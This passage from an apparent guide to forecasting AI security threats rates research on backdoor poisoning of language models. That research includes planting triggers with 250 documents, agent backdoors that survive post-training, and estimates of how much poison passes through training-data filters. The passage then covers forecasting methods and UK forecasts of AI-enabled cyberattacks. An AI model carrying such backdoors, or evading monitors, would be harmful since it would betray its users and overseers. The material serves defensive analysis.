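- *What would lower it:* The vendor releases a fix and outside researchers fail to get around it.

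## A worked example: rating an early result on poisoned training data

The invoice attack is fictional, so its ratings can't be checked against later events. A finding from October 2025 makes a better test, because other researchers have had fourteen months to check it, extend it and look for defences. It concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text where an AI developer will collect training data, so that the finished model learns something the attacker wants. The study and its follow-ups are real, but the two analysts, their ratings and their probabilities are invented for illustration.

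### What the study found

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anybody can post. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That share is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so large models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

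The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They normally used about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a certain phrase. The behaviour they chose was producing gibberish, which is harmless.

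The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured how much less predictable a model's output became after the phrase. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text, and the average rises for 250 documents ended above 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

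In smaller experiments, the team made a partly trained open model switch from English to German, and fine-tuned two finished chat models to obey harmful requests. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples.) The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples for one chat model from 1,000 to 100,000.

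The study has three main limits. Its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes in its own account that earlier work had found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. Finally, Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a model into a usable assistant before release. In the limited tests in their appendix, the backdoors did not survive.

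### What other researchers found next

An outside team has confirmed part of the result. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But the number needed changed with the task, and no run here succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. The team also assumed a much more powerful attacker, who trained and published the model.

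Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack succeed. In one fine-tuning experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the backdoor worked on 72% of the relevant prompts. A developer who tests suspicious data in isolation could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

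The most important extension is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether poisoned web text can make an AI agent do real damage. They trained agents of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and gave them full, clean post-training. The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about half a million documents for the largest agent. In the most successful version, that agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test requests, and in 51% of single attempts. In another version, it did so at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of requests.

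With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at all three sizes. This is good evidence that 250 documents are not enough for a harmful attack, at least in small models. It does not refute Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour, measured these runs only after post-training, and trained each of these models just once.

Planted text must also reach the training data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on public web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

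0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through the filters, which Graf and colleagues think is possible with automated posting. Their estimate depends on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

Defences have had mixed results. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 defences that work on the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

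Other defences work on the model or its actions. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a training method that weakens backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the phrase that triggers them. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing detection methods when the defender knows the attacker's aim but may not have the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action an agent tries to take before allowing it to run. The monitor caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious actions used the same command.

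### Filling in the rating sheet

The first analyst fills in the sheet twice, once with what was known on publication and once with what is known now.

| Dimension | October 9, 2025 | December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | One new paper | Wide, but many mentions repeat the same figure |
| Source reliability | B: several authors had a record of work on poisoning | B |
| Information credibility | 2 for the gibberish result: 72 models, consistent results | 2 for the gibberish result; 4 for the claim that 250 documents can plant a harmful action in a commercial model |
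| Independent tests | None | One outside test of the rule about numbers, in fine-tuning only |
| Realism | Low: small models, harmless behaviour, no realistic post-training | Moderate: full post-training, but still small models |
| Access needed | Low: the attacker only has to post text | Low, but filters would stop most of it |
| Authors' interests | Anthropic sells models of the kind at risk | The same |
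| Maturity stage | Feasible | Feasible |
| Potential impact, rated separately | Low for gibberish, high for harmful actions | The same; a harmful command could reach every user of a model |

The first date comes from a notice by Davies and Gal (2025), two of the authors, that has the same title as the paper. The letter B is a judgement about the team's record, and another analyst might choose A. The number would be easier to improve if outsiders could rerun the experiment, but Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help attackers, and training a model with 13 billion parameters is expensive.

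*Spread* has grown much faster than the evidence. Three publications from 2026 discuss the result, but none adds a new test. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats the figure of 250 and reports that the International AI Safety Report highlighted it. In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, published in IT Pro on December 4, 2026, Anand (2026) still said that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a language model. Both figures appear to come from the same 72 models, and "mislead" suggests far more than producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, warning that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

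The paper by Hu and colleagues is new evidence, but two of its authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also co-wrote the original, so the analyst doesn't count it as an independent test. The shared authorship is less of a worry than usual because the zeros for 250 documents count against the most alarming reading of the original paper.

The *maturity stage* takes the most care, because people are already trying to poison AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make chatbots useless. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows intent and some skill, but a search summary can repeat a hoax from a web page retrieved for that search, even if the model learned nothing from the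 hoax in training.

Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss a related danger in *Trained to betray*, where poisoned datasets and ready-made models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. That attack enters at a later stage of training, so it belongs in a separate entry. The analyst keeps the label "feasible" for backdoors planted through public web text.

### Turning the concern into a question

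"Anybody can poison a chatbot with 250 web pages" is a concern, and nobody could say on a given date whether it had come true. The analyst turns it into a question in six steps:

1. *Choose an event that matters to the reader.* The security officer cares whether outsiders can plant a backdoor in a model the company might use. Another laboratory result would not be such an event.
2. *Define the words people could read differently.* "Backdoor" means a behaviour that a particular input sets off and that the developer did not intend. "Outsiders" means people with no access to the developer's systems.
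3. *Set a date.* It should be near enough for someone to learn from the answer. The analyst picks December 31, 2027.
4. *Name the deciding source.* Here it is a public statement by the model's developer or a national cyber agency. If they disagree, the agency's statement counts.
5. *Say who decides and what happens if there is no news.* A colleague who made no forecast checks the sources in January 2028. If neither source has confirmed a case, the answer is no.
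6. *Try the question on awkward cases.* If two colleagues give different answers, the wording needs more work.

The result is longer than the original concern but much easier to settle:

> By December 31, 2027, will the developer of a publicly available language model, or a national cyber agency, publicly confirm that outsiders planted a working backdoor in that model by placing text on the public web before its training?

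The awkward cases show what the wording includes.

| Case | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI search summary repeats a planted hoax | No | The model may have read it only when answering |
| Somebody publishes a free model that they poisoned themselves | No | The attacker is the developer |
| A developer finds planted text and deletes it before training | No | No backdoor resulted |
| A security firm reports a backdoor, but the developer denies it and no agency comments | No | Neither deciding source has confirmed it |
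| Researchers plant a harmless backdoor this way, and the developer confirms it | Yes | The question does not depend on motive |

The last case may surprise the security officer, who was thinking of criminals. The analyst keeps it because a harmless success would show that the route works on a real product. An officer who wants to know only about criminals needs a narrower question, and the probability of a "yes" will be lower.

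### A base rate and visible adjustments

A base rate needs comparable cases, and here there are hardly any. The first analyst uses the record of this kind of attack rather than the share of ordinary software flaws that attackers exploit, because planting text before a model exists is a very different task from exploiting a flaw. Researchers argued in early 2023 that outsiders could tamper with web-scale training data, and the analyst assumes that nobody has confirmed a qualifying case in the nearly four years since.

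That does not make the probability zero. A common way to handle such records is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance in the next period = (past events + 1) ÷ (past periods + 2)

No events in four years gives 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, for the next year. Extending this to the thirteen months in the question gives about 18%. Counting in months instead of years gives about 22%, which shows how rough the method is. The analyst starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and multiplies the odds at each step.

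| Step | Multiply the odds by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 20% |
| The rule begins by treating very high rates as plausible, but this attack needs several things to go right | 0.5 | 11% |
| More people are trying, and the idea is better known | 1.5 | 16% |
| Developers know about the problem and have more defences to choose from | 0.7 | 12% |

After correcting the starting point, the analyst should adjust only for what has changed. Little planted text gets through the filters, but that was also true during the four quiet years, so the record already reflects it and another step would count it twice. Multiplying the final probability by 0.13% would also make no sense, because that figure is the chance for a single attempted page.

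The first analyst's statement reads:

> A developer or national cyber agency is highly unlikely (about 12%, range 5–25%) to confirm such a backdoor by December 31, 2027. Confidence in this estimate is low.

Confidence is low mainly because there is no past case to learn from and outsiders know little about how commercial developers filter their data. The subject is also changing quickly, and one confirmed incident would settle the question. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but it is one person's work, and a panel might have caught mistakes in it.

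### A second analyst disagrees

The second analyst accepts every line of the sheet but rates the signal's strength "moderate", while the first rates it "low". Both use the definitions from the invoice example, with "products" read as "models", so "moderate" requires independent tests on at least two models. The second analyst counts the original study and the test by Pallakonda and colleagues. The first excludes both because neither used web text to plant a harmful behaviour that survived post-training.

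The two analysts are rating different claims. The first analyst's "low" is right for the claim that a few hundred web pages can compromise a commercial model. The second's "moderate" is reasonable for the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Entering the two claims separately in the register removes the disagreement.

The analysts do disagree about likelihood. The second analyst makes the same adjustments and then multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the probability from 12% to 28%, or from "highly unlikely" to "unlikely". The second analyst does this because Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models when they poisoned 0.1% of the text, and commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

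The first analyst points out that Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained models to prefer one company over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since a preference between companies is not a command, and Graf's largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. But together they don't support a general rule that size makes poisoning easier.

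The runs with less poison weaken the second analyst's case further. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents with one type of trigger, the success rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. There is no clear trend in these figures, although each comes from a single training run. The trend at 0.1% is firmer, but it required about half a million documents for the largest model. At Graf's rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the training data.

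The second analyst's one good reply is that perhaps few people were trying to poison commercial models during the four quiet years, even though the models were already very large. If so, the record is little evidence of how vulnerable they are. That possibility justifies a wider range and low confidence, but it hardly justifies tripling the odds, so 12% is the better-supported estimate for now.

The register should still show both figures and the reason for the gap. An average of 20% would hide that the analysts disagree about only one thing, which researchers could test. They would need to plant a harmful behaviour in models of 13 billion parameters or more, using a few hundred to a few thousand documents, and train each version several times. If the attack succeeded more often in larger models after full post-training, the first analyst would have to raise their estimate towards 28%.

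## From rating to monitoring and action

The experiment that could settle the two analysts' disagreement may be a year away, and someone has to watch for it. Meanwhile, the security officer has to decide whether to spend money based on estimates that may soon change.

### Keeping the register

The most important rule for a signal register is never to overwrite anything. When an estimate changes, the analyst adds a dated line and leaves the old one in place with its reason. Otherwise, people tend to remember having been closer to the truth than they were. PHIA similarly tells analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier published ones, and to keep a fully referenced copy that includes evidence against it. The invoice entry might develop like this (all later events are invented):

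| Date | Likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2026 | 30% | First entry |
| March 5, 2027 | 52% | Insurers have begun to ask about AI assistants in claims forms |
| June 5, 2027 | 20% | The vendor's fix has withstood outside tests, and six months have passed without a confirmed theft |
| January 4, 2028 | Closed: no | Nobody confirmed a theft by the deadline |

Each open entry needs a review date and a few indicators, each with a named person to check it. An indicator should be specific enough for two people to agree on the answer, such as "Ask our insurance broker each quarter whether claims forms mention AI assistants" rather than "Watch for criminal interest."

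The team should also agree in advance what changes an entry:

- *Raise the strength* when the evidence meets the next definition, for example when an independent group repeats the attack on a second product.
- *Lower the strength* when the authors withdraw the result or competent groups fail to reproduce it.
- *Change the likelihood* when an indicator appears, or when a review date arrives and it has not.
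- *Close the entry* when the deciding source confirms the event or the deadline passes.

If an attack starts to look implausible, the team can stop spending time on it but should keep the entry open and record the outcome at the deadline. Dropping embarrassing forecasts would make the team's record look better than its judgement was.

Reviews also need a regular schedule. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes how Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government foresight office, spends an hour every Monday discussing new signals. Staff group signals that may point to the same larger change, rank the groups with colleagues from outside the office, and use them to alert other teams. An AI security team could do the same with entries that look minor on their own, such as three small flaws in how different assistants store memories.

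### How an indicator changes an estimate

An indicator is useful only if it is more likely to appear when the event is coming than when it is not. Before the March review, the analyst therefore writes down two guesses at the chance that insurers will have begun asking about AI assistants by March. The guess is 50% if someone is going to confirm a theft by the end of 2027, and 20% if not, because insurers sometimes ask about risks that never materialise.

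Imagine 100 equally likely futures. At 30%, a theft comes to light in 30 of them, and insurers ask by March in 15 of those. In the other 70 futures, they ask in 14. If insurers do ask, the analyst must be in one of these 29 futures, and 15 of them include a theft:

15 ÷ (15 + 14) ≈ 52%

Multiplying the odds of 30 to 70 by the likelihood ratio, 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5, gives the same answer.

If insurers had not asked by March, the estimate should have fallen to 15 ÷ 71, or about 21%. Teams often forget this step because no event prompts them to do it. If an analyst raises estimates when indicators appear but never lowers them when they don't, the estimates will drift upwards. Analysts should also record the two guesses in the register before March, since it is easy to find any news impressive after reading it.

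Estimates also need updating as time passes. If the risk of a confirmed theft were spread evenly over the period, a 30% estimate should fall to about 16% halfway to the deadline if no theft has been confirmed. For a new attack, the risk may grow as criminals learn the method, so the estimate could fall more slowly. An entry still at 30% a week before its deadline is almost certainly out of date.

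### How long before open models catch up

Analysts can estimate how much time is left to prepare partly from the lag between closed and open-weight AI models. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies. If a dangerous skill appears first in closed models, the lag is roughly the time before criminals can use it without those controls.

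In October 2026, Barry estimated this lag for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

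Other estimates are a little shorter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from long simulated break-ins, on which AISI had less evidence. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026, but for general ability rather than cybersecurity. Analysts should therefore record which skill each figure covers.

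The lag is also an average over past models, and a big jump could take longer to copy. AISI said in July that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large advances that two closed models had made in April, but by December they were doing so. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open model whose weights came out in November performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports a lag of about five months, between Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. This case is less clear because Anthropic sells closed models and Epoch AI's index still puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

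The analyst applies the lag by counting from the date a closed model first showed the skill. Suppose a closed model released on November 1, 2026 can write hidden instructions and test them on thousands of AI assistants without help. Adding four to seven months gives March to June 2027 for an open model that can do the same. If the company needs five months to install new payment controls, it can't wait until the March review to start installing them.

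This date is not a forecast of the first theft, because criminals may get around a closed model's safeguards earlier or take months to use an open one. They may also need very little time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

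### When a small probability justifies action

Suppose a large company lets its AI assistants pay suppliers, and could lose $5 million to the invoice attack before anyone noticed. A separate approval system would cost $200,000 for the year. If the company buys it and the system works perfectly, the company pays $200,000 whether or not an attack comes. Without the system, it pays nothing if there is no attack and $5 million if there is one, so its expected loss is the probability *p* times $5 million. Buying is cheaper on average when

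p × $5,000,000 > $200,000, or p > 4%

In general, the company should act when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the avoidable loss. The avoidable loss is usually less than the total loss because few measures work perfectly. If the system would prevent only half the loss, the avoidable loss is $2.5 million and the threshold doubles to 8%.

| Chance of an attack on this company | Average saving if the system prevents all of the loss | Average saving if it prevents half |
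|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 4% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 6% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 8% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $250,000 |

At a probability of 6%, the system is worth $200,000 if it prevents the whole loss but not if it prevents only half. The officer might therefore learn more from testing the system than from refining the forecast. At 5%, which the British yardstick calls a "remote chance", a fully effective system still pays for itself. An officer who ignored every entry marked "unlikely" or below would miss many measures worth buying.

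The probability in the rule is the chance that *this* company suffers the loss during the year the money covers, not the register's 30%.

The rule also treats a $5 million loss as 25 times as bad as a $200,000 cost. A company that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should act at a lower probability. The threshold also depends heavily on the size of the loss, which is often the least certain number. Someone who wants the system could assume a $50 million theft instead, which would lower the threshold to 0.4%. The analyst should therefore record the source of the loss figure, as with the probability.

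### What low confidence should change

If the officer had to decide today and could never revisit the decision, low confidence would not affect this calculation. A 6% chance exceeds the 4% threshold whether it comes from years of data or from one paper. But the officer can usually decide again later, so it also matters how far new information could move the estimate.

Suppose the approval system prevents the whole loss. The chance of an attack after the March review is 6%, and there is a further 1% chance of one before it. Confidence is low, and by March the estimate will have moved either to 18% (with a probability of one in four) or to 2% (three in four). At 18% the company would buy the system, and at 2% it would not. The average cost of waiting is then:

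- $50,000 for the one-in-four chance of buying the system in March
- $75,000 for the three-in-four chance of going without it and facing a 2% risk
- $50,000 for the 1% risk of an attack before March

This totals $175,000, less than the $200,000 cost of buying now. If confidence were high and the estimate were sure to stay at 6%, the company would buy the system in March anyway, so waiting would only add the $50,000 risk.

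The company's third choice is to cap the assistants' payments until March, which costs $10,000 in delays and, in this example, prevents any loss before then.

| Choice | Average cost if confidence is low | Average cost if confidence is high |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the system now | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Do nothing until March, then decide | $175,000 | $250,000 |
| Cap payments until March, then decide | $135,000 | $210,000 |

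With low confidence, the cap is the best choice because it is cheap, can be lifted, and gives the company time to learn more. This adds numbers to the reasoning behind Ansoff's staged responses. With high confidence, the company should buy the system immediately.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the information will arrive, and it is a worse choice when the danger is close. If the risk before March were 2% instead of 1%, doing nothing would cost $225,000 on average, more than buying now.

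### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice but find it harder to reverse a decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version, in which early measures may also prove unnecessary and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to limit the harm.

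Those who would wait give different reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them.

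Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these views and argue against them. They point out that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose; Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful flights. The paper also describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. Its main point is that a government that demands strong evidence before it requires any disclosure makes that evidence harder to get.

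The history of tobacco shows that some calls for evidence are delaying tactics, but not that all of them are. Evidence can also be biased towards alarm, since security firms profit from frightening results. The argument about disclosure is much stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it leaves less to disagree about. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. A duty to report incidents commits a government to far less than a ban, and it produces the data that both sides want. So a weak signal can justify a reporting rule long before it justifies a ban, although reporting rules also cost money and can stay in force after they stop being useful.

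The dilemma is hardest when clear evidence would come too late to act on. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of losing control of AI systems. If progress is extremely fast and systems often hide their aims, waiting until the risk is clear may leave too little time for the technical work needed to prevent it.

The risk of acting on a weak signal is smallest when the precaution is worth taking anyway. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Organisations would have had to make this change eventually, so most of the work will not be wasted even if the discoveries turn out to matter less than feared.

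### Scoring the forecasts

Once entries close, the team can check its probabilities. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% will score 0.25.

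The invoice entry had three forecasts before it closed as "no", and they score 0.09, 0.27 and 0.04. Using only the last score would overstate the analyst's accuracy, because the analyst had seen most of the evidence by then. Averaging the scores, weighted by how long each forecast stood, gives about 0.10. An analyst who had left the estimate at 30% would have scored slightly better, but that doesn't show that the March update was a mistake, because one outcome can't show whether a probability was right.

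The team needs many forecasts and a second measure for that. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they rate at 30% will happen. Suppose three analysts each forecast the same 50 events, of which ten happen. Bo and Cy pick the same ten events as the most likely, and six of those happen.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Calibration | Average Brier score |
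|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for every event | Perfect | 0.16 |
| Bo | 60% for the ten picked events, 10% for the other 40 | Perfect | 0.12 |
| Cy | 95% for the ten picked events, 2% for the other 40 | Poor: far too sure | 0.15 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help the officer decide which threats to deal with first. Cy scores slightly better despite being badly calibrated, because Cy can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A team should look at both measures, and should compare people's scores only on the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

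When an analyst has made only a few forecasts, their track record mostly reflects luck. The table below shows the range within which a perfectly calibrated analyst's hit rate on events rated at 30% would fall about 95% of the time.

| Settled forecasts at 30% | Share of events that could easily happen by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2–58% |
| 50 | 17–43% |
| 100 | 21–39% |
| 200 | 24–36% |

After ten forecasts, the team can't tell a good analyst from one whose "30%" events happen 50% of the time. Even after 100, it would often fail to notice if they happened 40% of the time. Bo's lead over Ana is also less secure than it looks, because a gap of that size would take about 90 questions, not 50, to stand out clearly from chance. As a rough guide, a few dozen settled forecasts can expose gross errors, and a record starts to become informative at around 100.

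Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If an analyst gives each of 20 events a 5% chance and none happen, the result fits that forecast well, but it would also fit a true chance of 1%. Forecasts that depend on the same cause also provide less evidence of accuracy than independent ones. If one software update prevents 15 thefts that were forecast separately, the team learns little more than it would from a single forecast.

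A team that adds a dozen entries a quarter would need about two years to make 100 forecasts, and would have to wait longer for them all to settle. It can build a track record faster by adding questions that settle within three months, such as whether a vendor will ship a promised fix. But skill at predicting software updates may not carry over to predicting crime, so the team should keep a separate record for each.

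## Official UK forecasts of AI-enabled attacks, checked against events

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published dated forecasts about AI and cyberattacks since January 2024. They use the terms of the British probability yardstick, so outsiders can convert them into numbers and compare them with events. The NCSC seldom specified what evidence would settle a forecast, which makes scoring harder.

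### The forecasts

The NCSC published the first forecast in the series, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. In November 2026 it published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, both of which contain forecasts to 2028. The 2026 judgements below are from the review, which Constantin (2026) summarised for The Next Web in *NCSC annual review*.

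| Published | Judgement | Word and range | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Almost certain (about 95% to under 100%) | "Over the next two years" |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve "more advanced uses" of AI | Unlikely (about 25–35%) | Before 2025 |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely (about 80–90%) | None given |
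| January 2024 | By helping novices break in, AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | Likely (about 55–75%) | "Over the next two years" |
| May 2025 | AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | By 2027 |
| May 2025 | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | To 2027 |
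| May 2025 | The most significant development will be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely | None given |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (about 40% to under 50%) | By 2027 |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | To 2027 |
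| May 2025 | There will be a "technical surprise" | Likely | None given |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure | Highly likely | By 2028 |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | By 2028 |

Neither of the first two texts includes a confidence rating. Readers can't tell whether the judgment of "unlikely" for fully automated attacks rests on secret intelligence about what attackers were building or on a general impression of the technology. A classified version of the 2025 text may include confidence ratings, since Tech Monitor quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the text, as saying that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

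In 2024 the NCSC stated an important assumption: there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as artificial general intelligence. It advised keeping this assumption under review. The 2024 forecasts were therefore conditional, and a breakthrough would have made them void rather than wrong. But a security officer has to prepare for both possibilities, and so needs an overall probability. If an attack has a 30% chance without a breakthrough and a 90% chance with one, and the chance of a breakthrough is 10%, the overall chance of the attack is 36% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%), which no longer falls in the "unlikely" range.

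In 2025 the NCSC dropped that assumption and wrote instead, "Technical surprise is likely." This describes a fast-moving field more frankly, but the NCSC doesn't explain which judgements a surprise would change, or whether the estimate of about 30% for fully automated attacks already allows for one. It could have made this clear by adding a confidence rating with a sentence of explanation.

Journalists also changed the probability words. Tech Monitor weakened the NCSC's "almost certainly" to "likely" when it reported that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. In 2026, ABC News ran an Associated Press story under the headline *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, which strengthened "highly likely" to a certainty. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief*, also omits the probability word and describes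 the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. It is therefore safer to score a forecast using the wording in the original document.

In June 2026, the NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The term used in November, "highly likely," is stronger but describes a different event, so it doesn't mean that the agency raised its estimate.

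### Judgements that events can settle

The two-year period covered by the first assessment ended in January 2026. Its main judgement, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, probably came true. Criminals were already using AI to increase both in 2024, according to the foreword of that year's annual review from the NCSC (2024). But the NCSC is confirming its own forecast, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from other causes of cybercrime. The review published in November 2026 doesn't separate them either. Constantin reports that the agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, but this count doesn't show how many involved AI.

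The ransomware judgement has a similar problem. In 2025, within the forecast period, a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, but threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking the victims' computers, so a strict scorer would not call it ransomware.

The judgement that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 appears to have been correct, since the largely automated operations that companies have publicly described came later. The reasoning behind it was less accurate, which a score for the dated judgement alone would not show. In 2024 the NCSC expected that attackers would need good data to train AI for sophisticated attacks, which would restrict such attacks to well-resourced groups, but the criminal in the 2025 case used a commercial model. The agency had allowed for this by giving a "realistic possibility" that these barriers would matter less as better models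 spread.

The 2025 judgements about how attackers would use AI look better. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had taken software meant for testing a company's defences, in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in, and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

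The NCSC found that the tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability. Best practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits its forecasts that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and would improve existing methods rather than create new ones. The evidence again comes from the agency that made the forecasts, but it named six of the tools, so other security teams can look for them in their own incidents.

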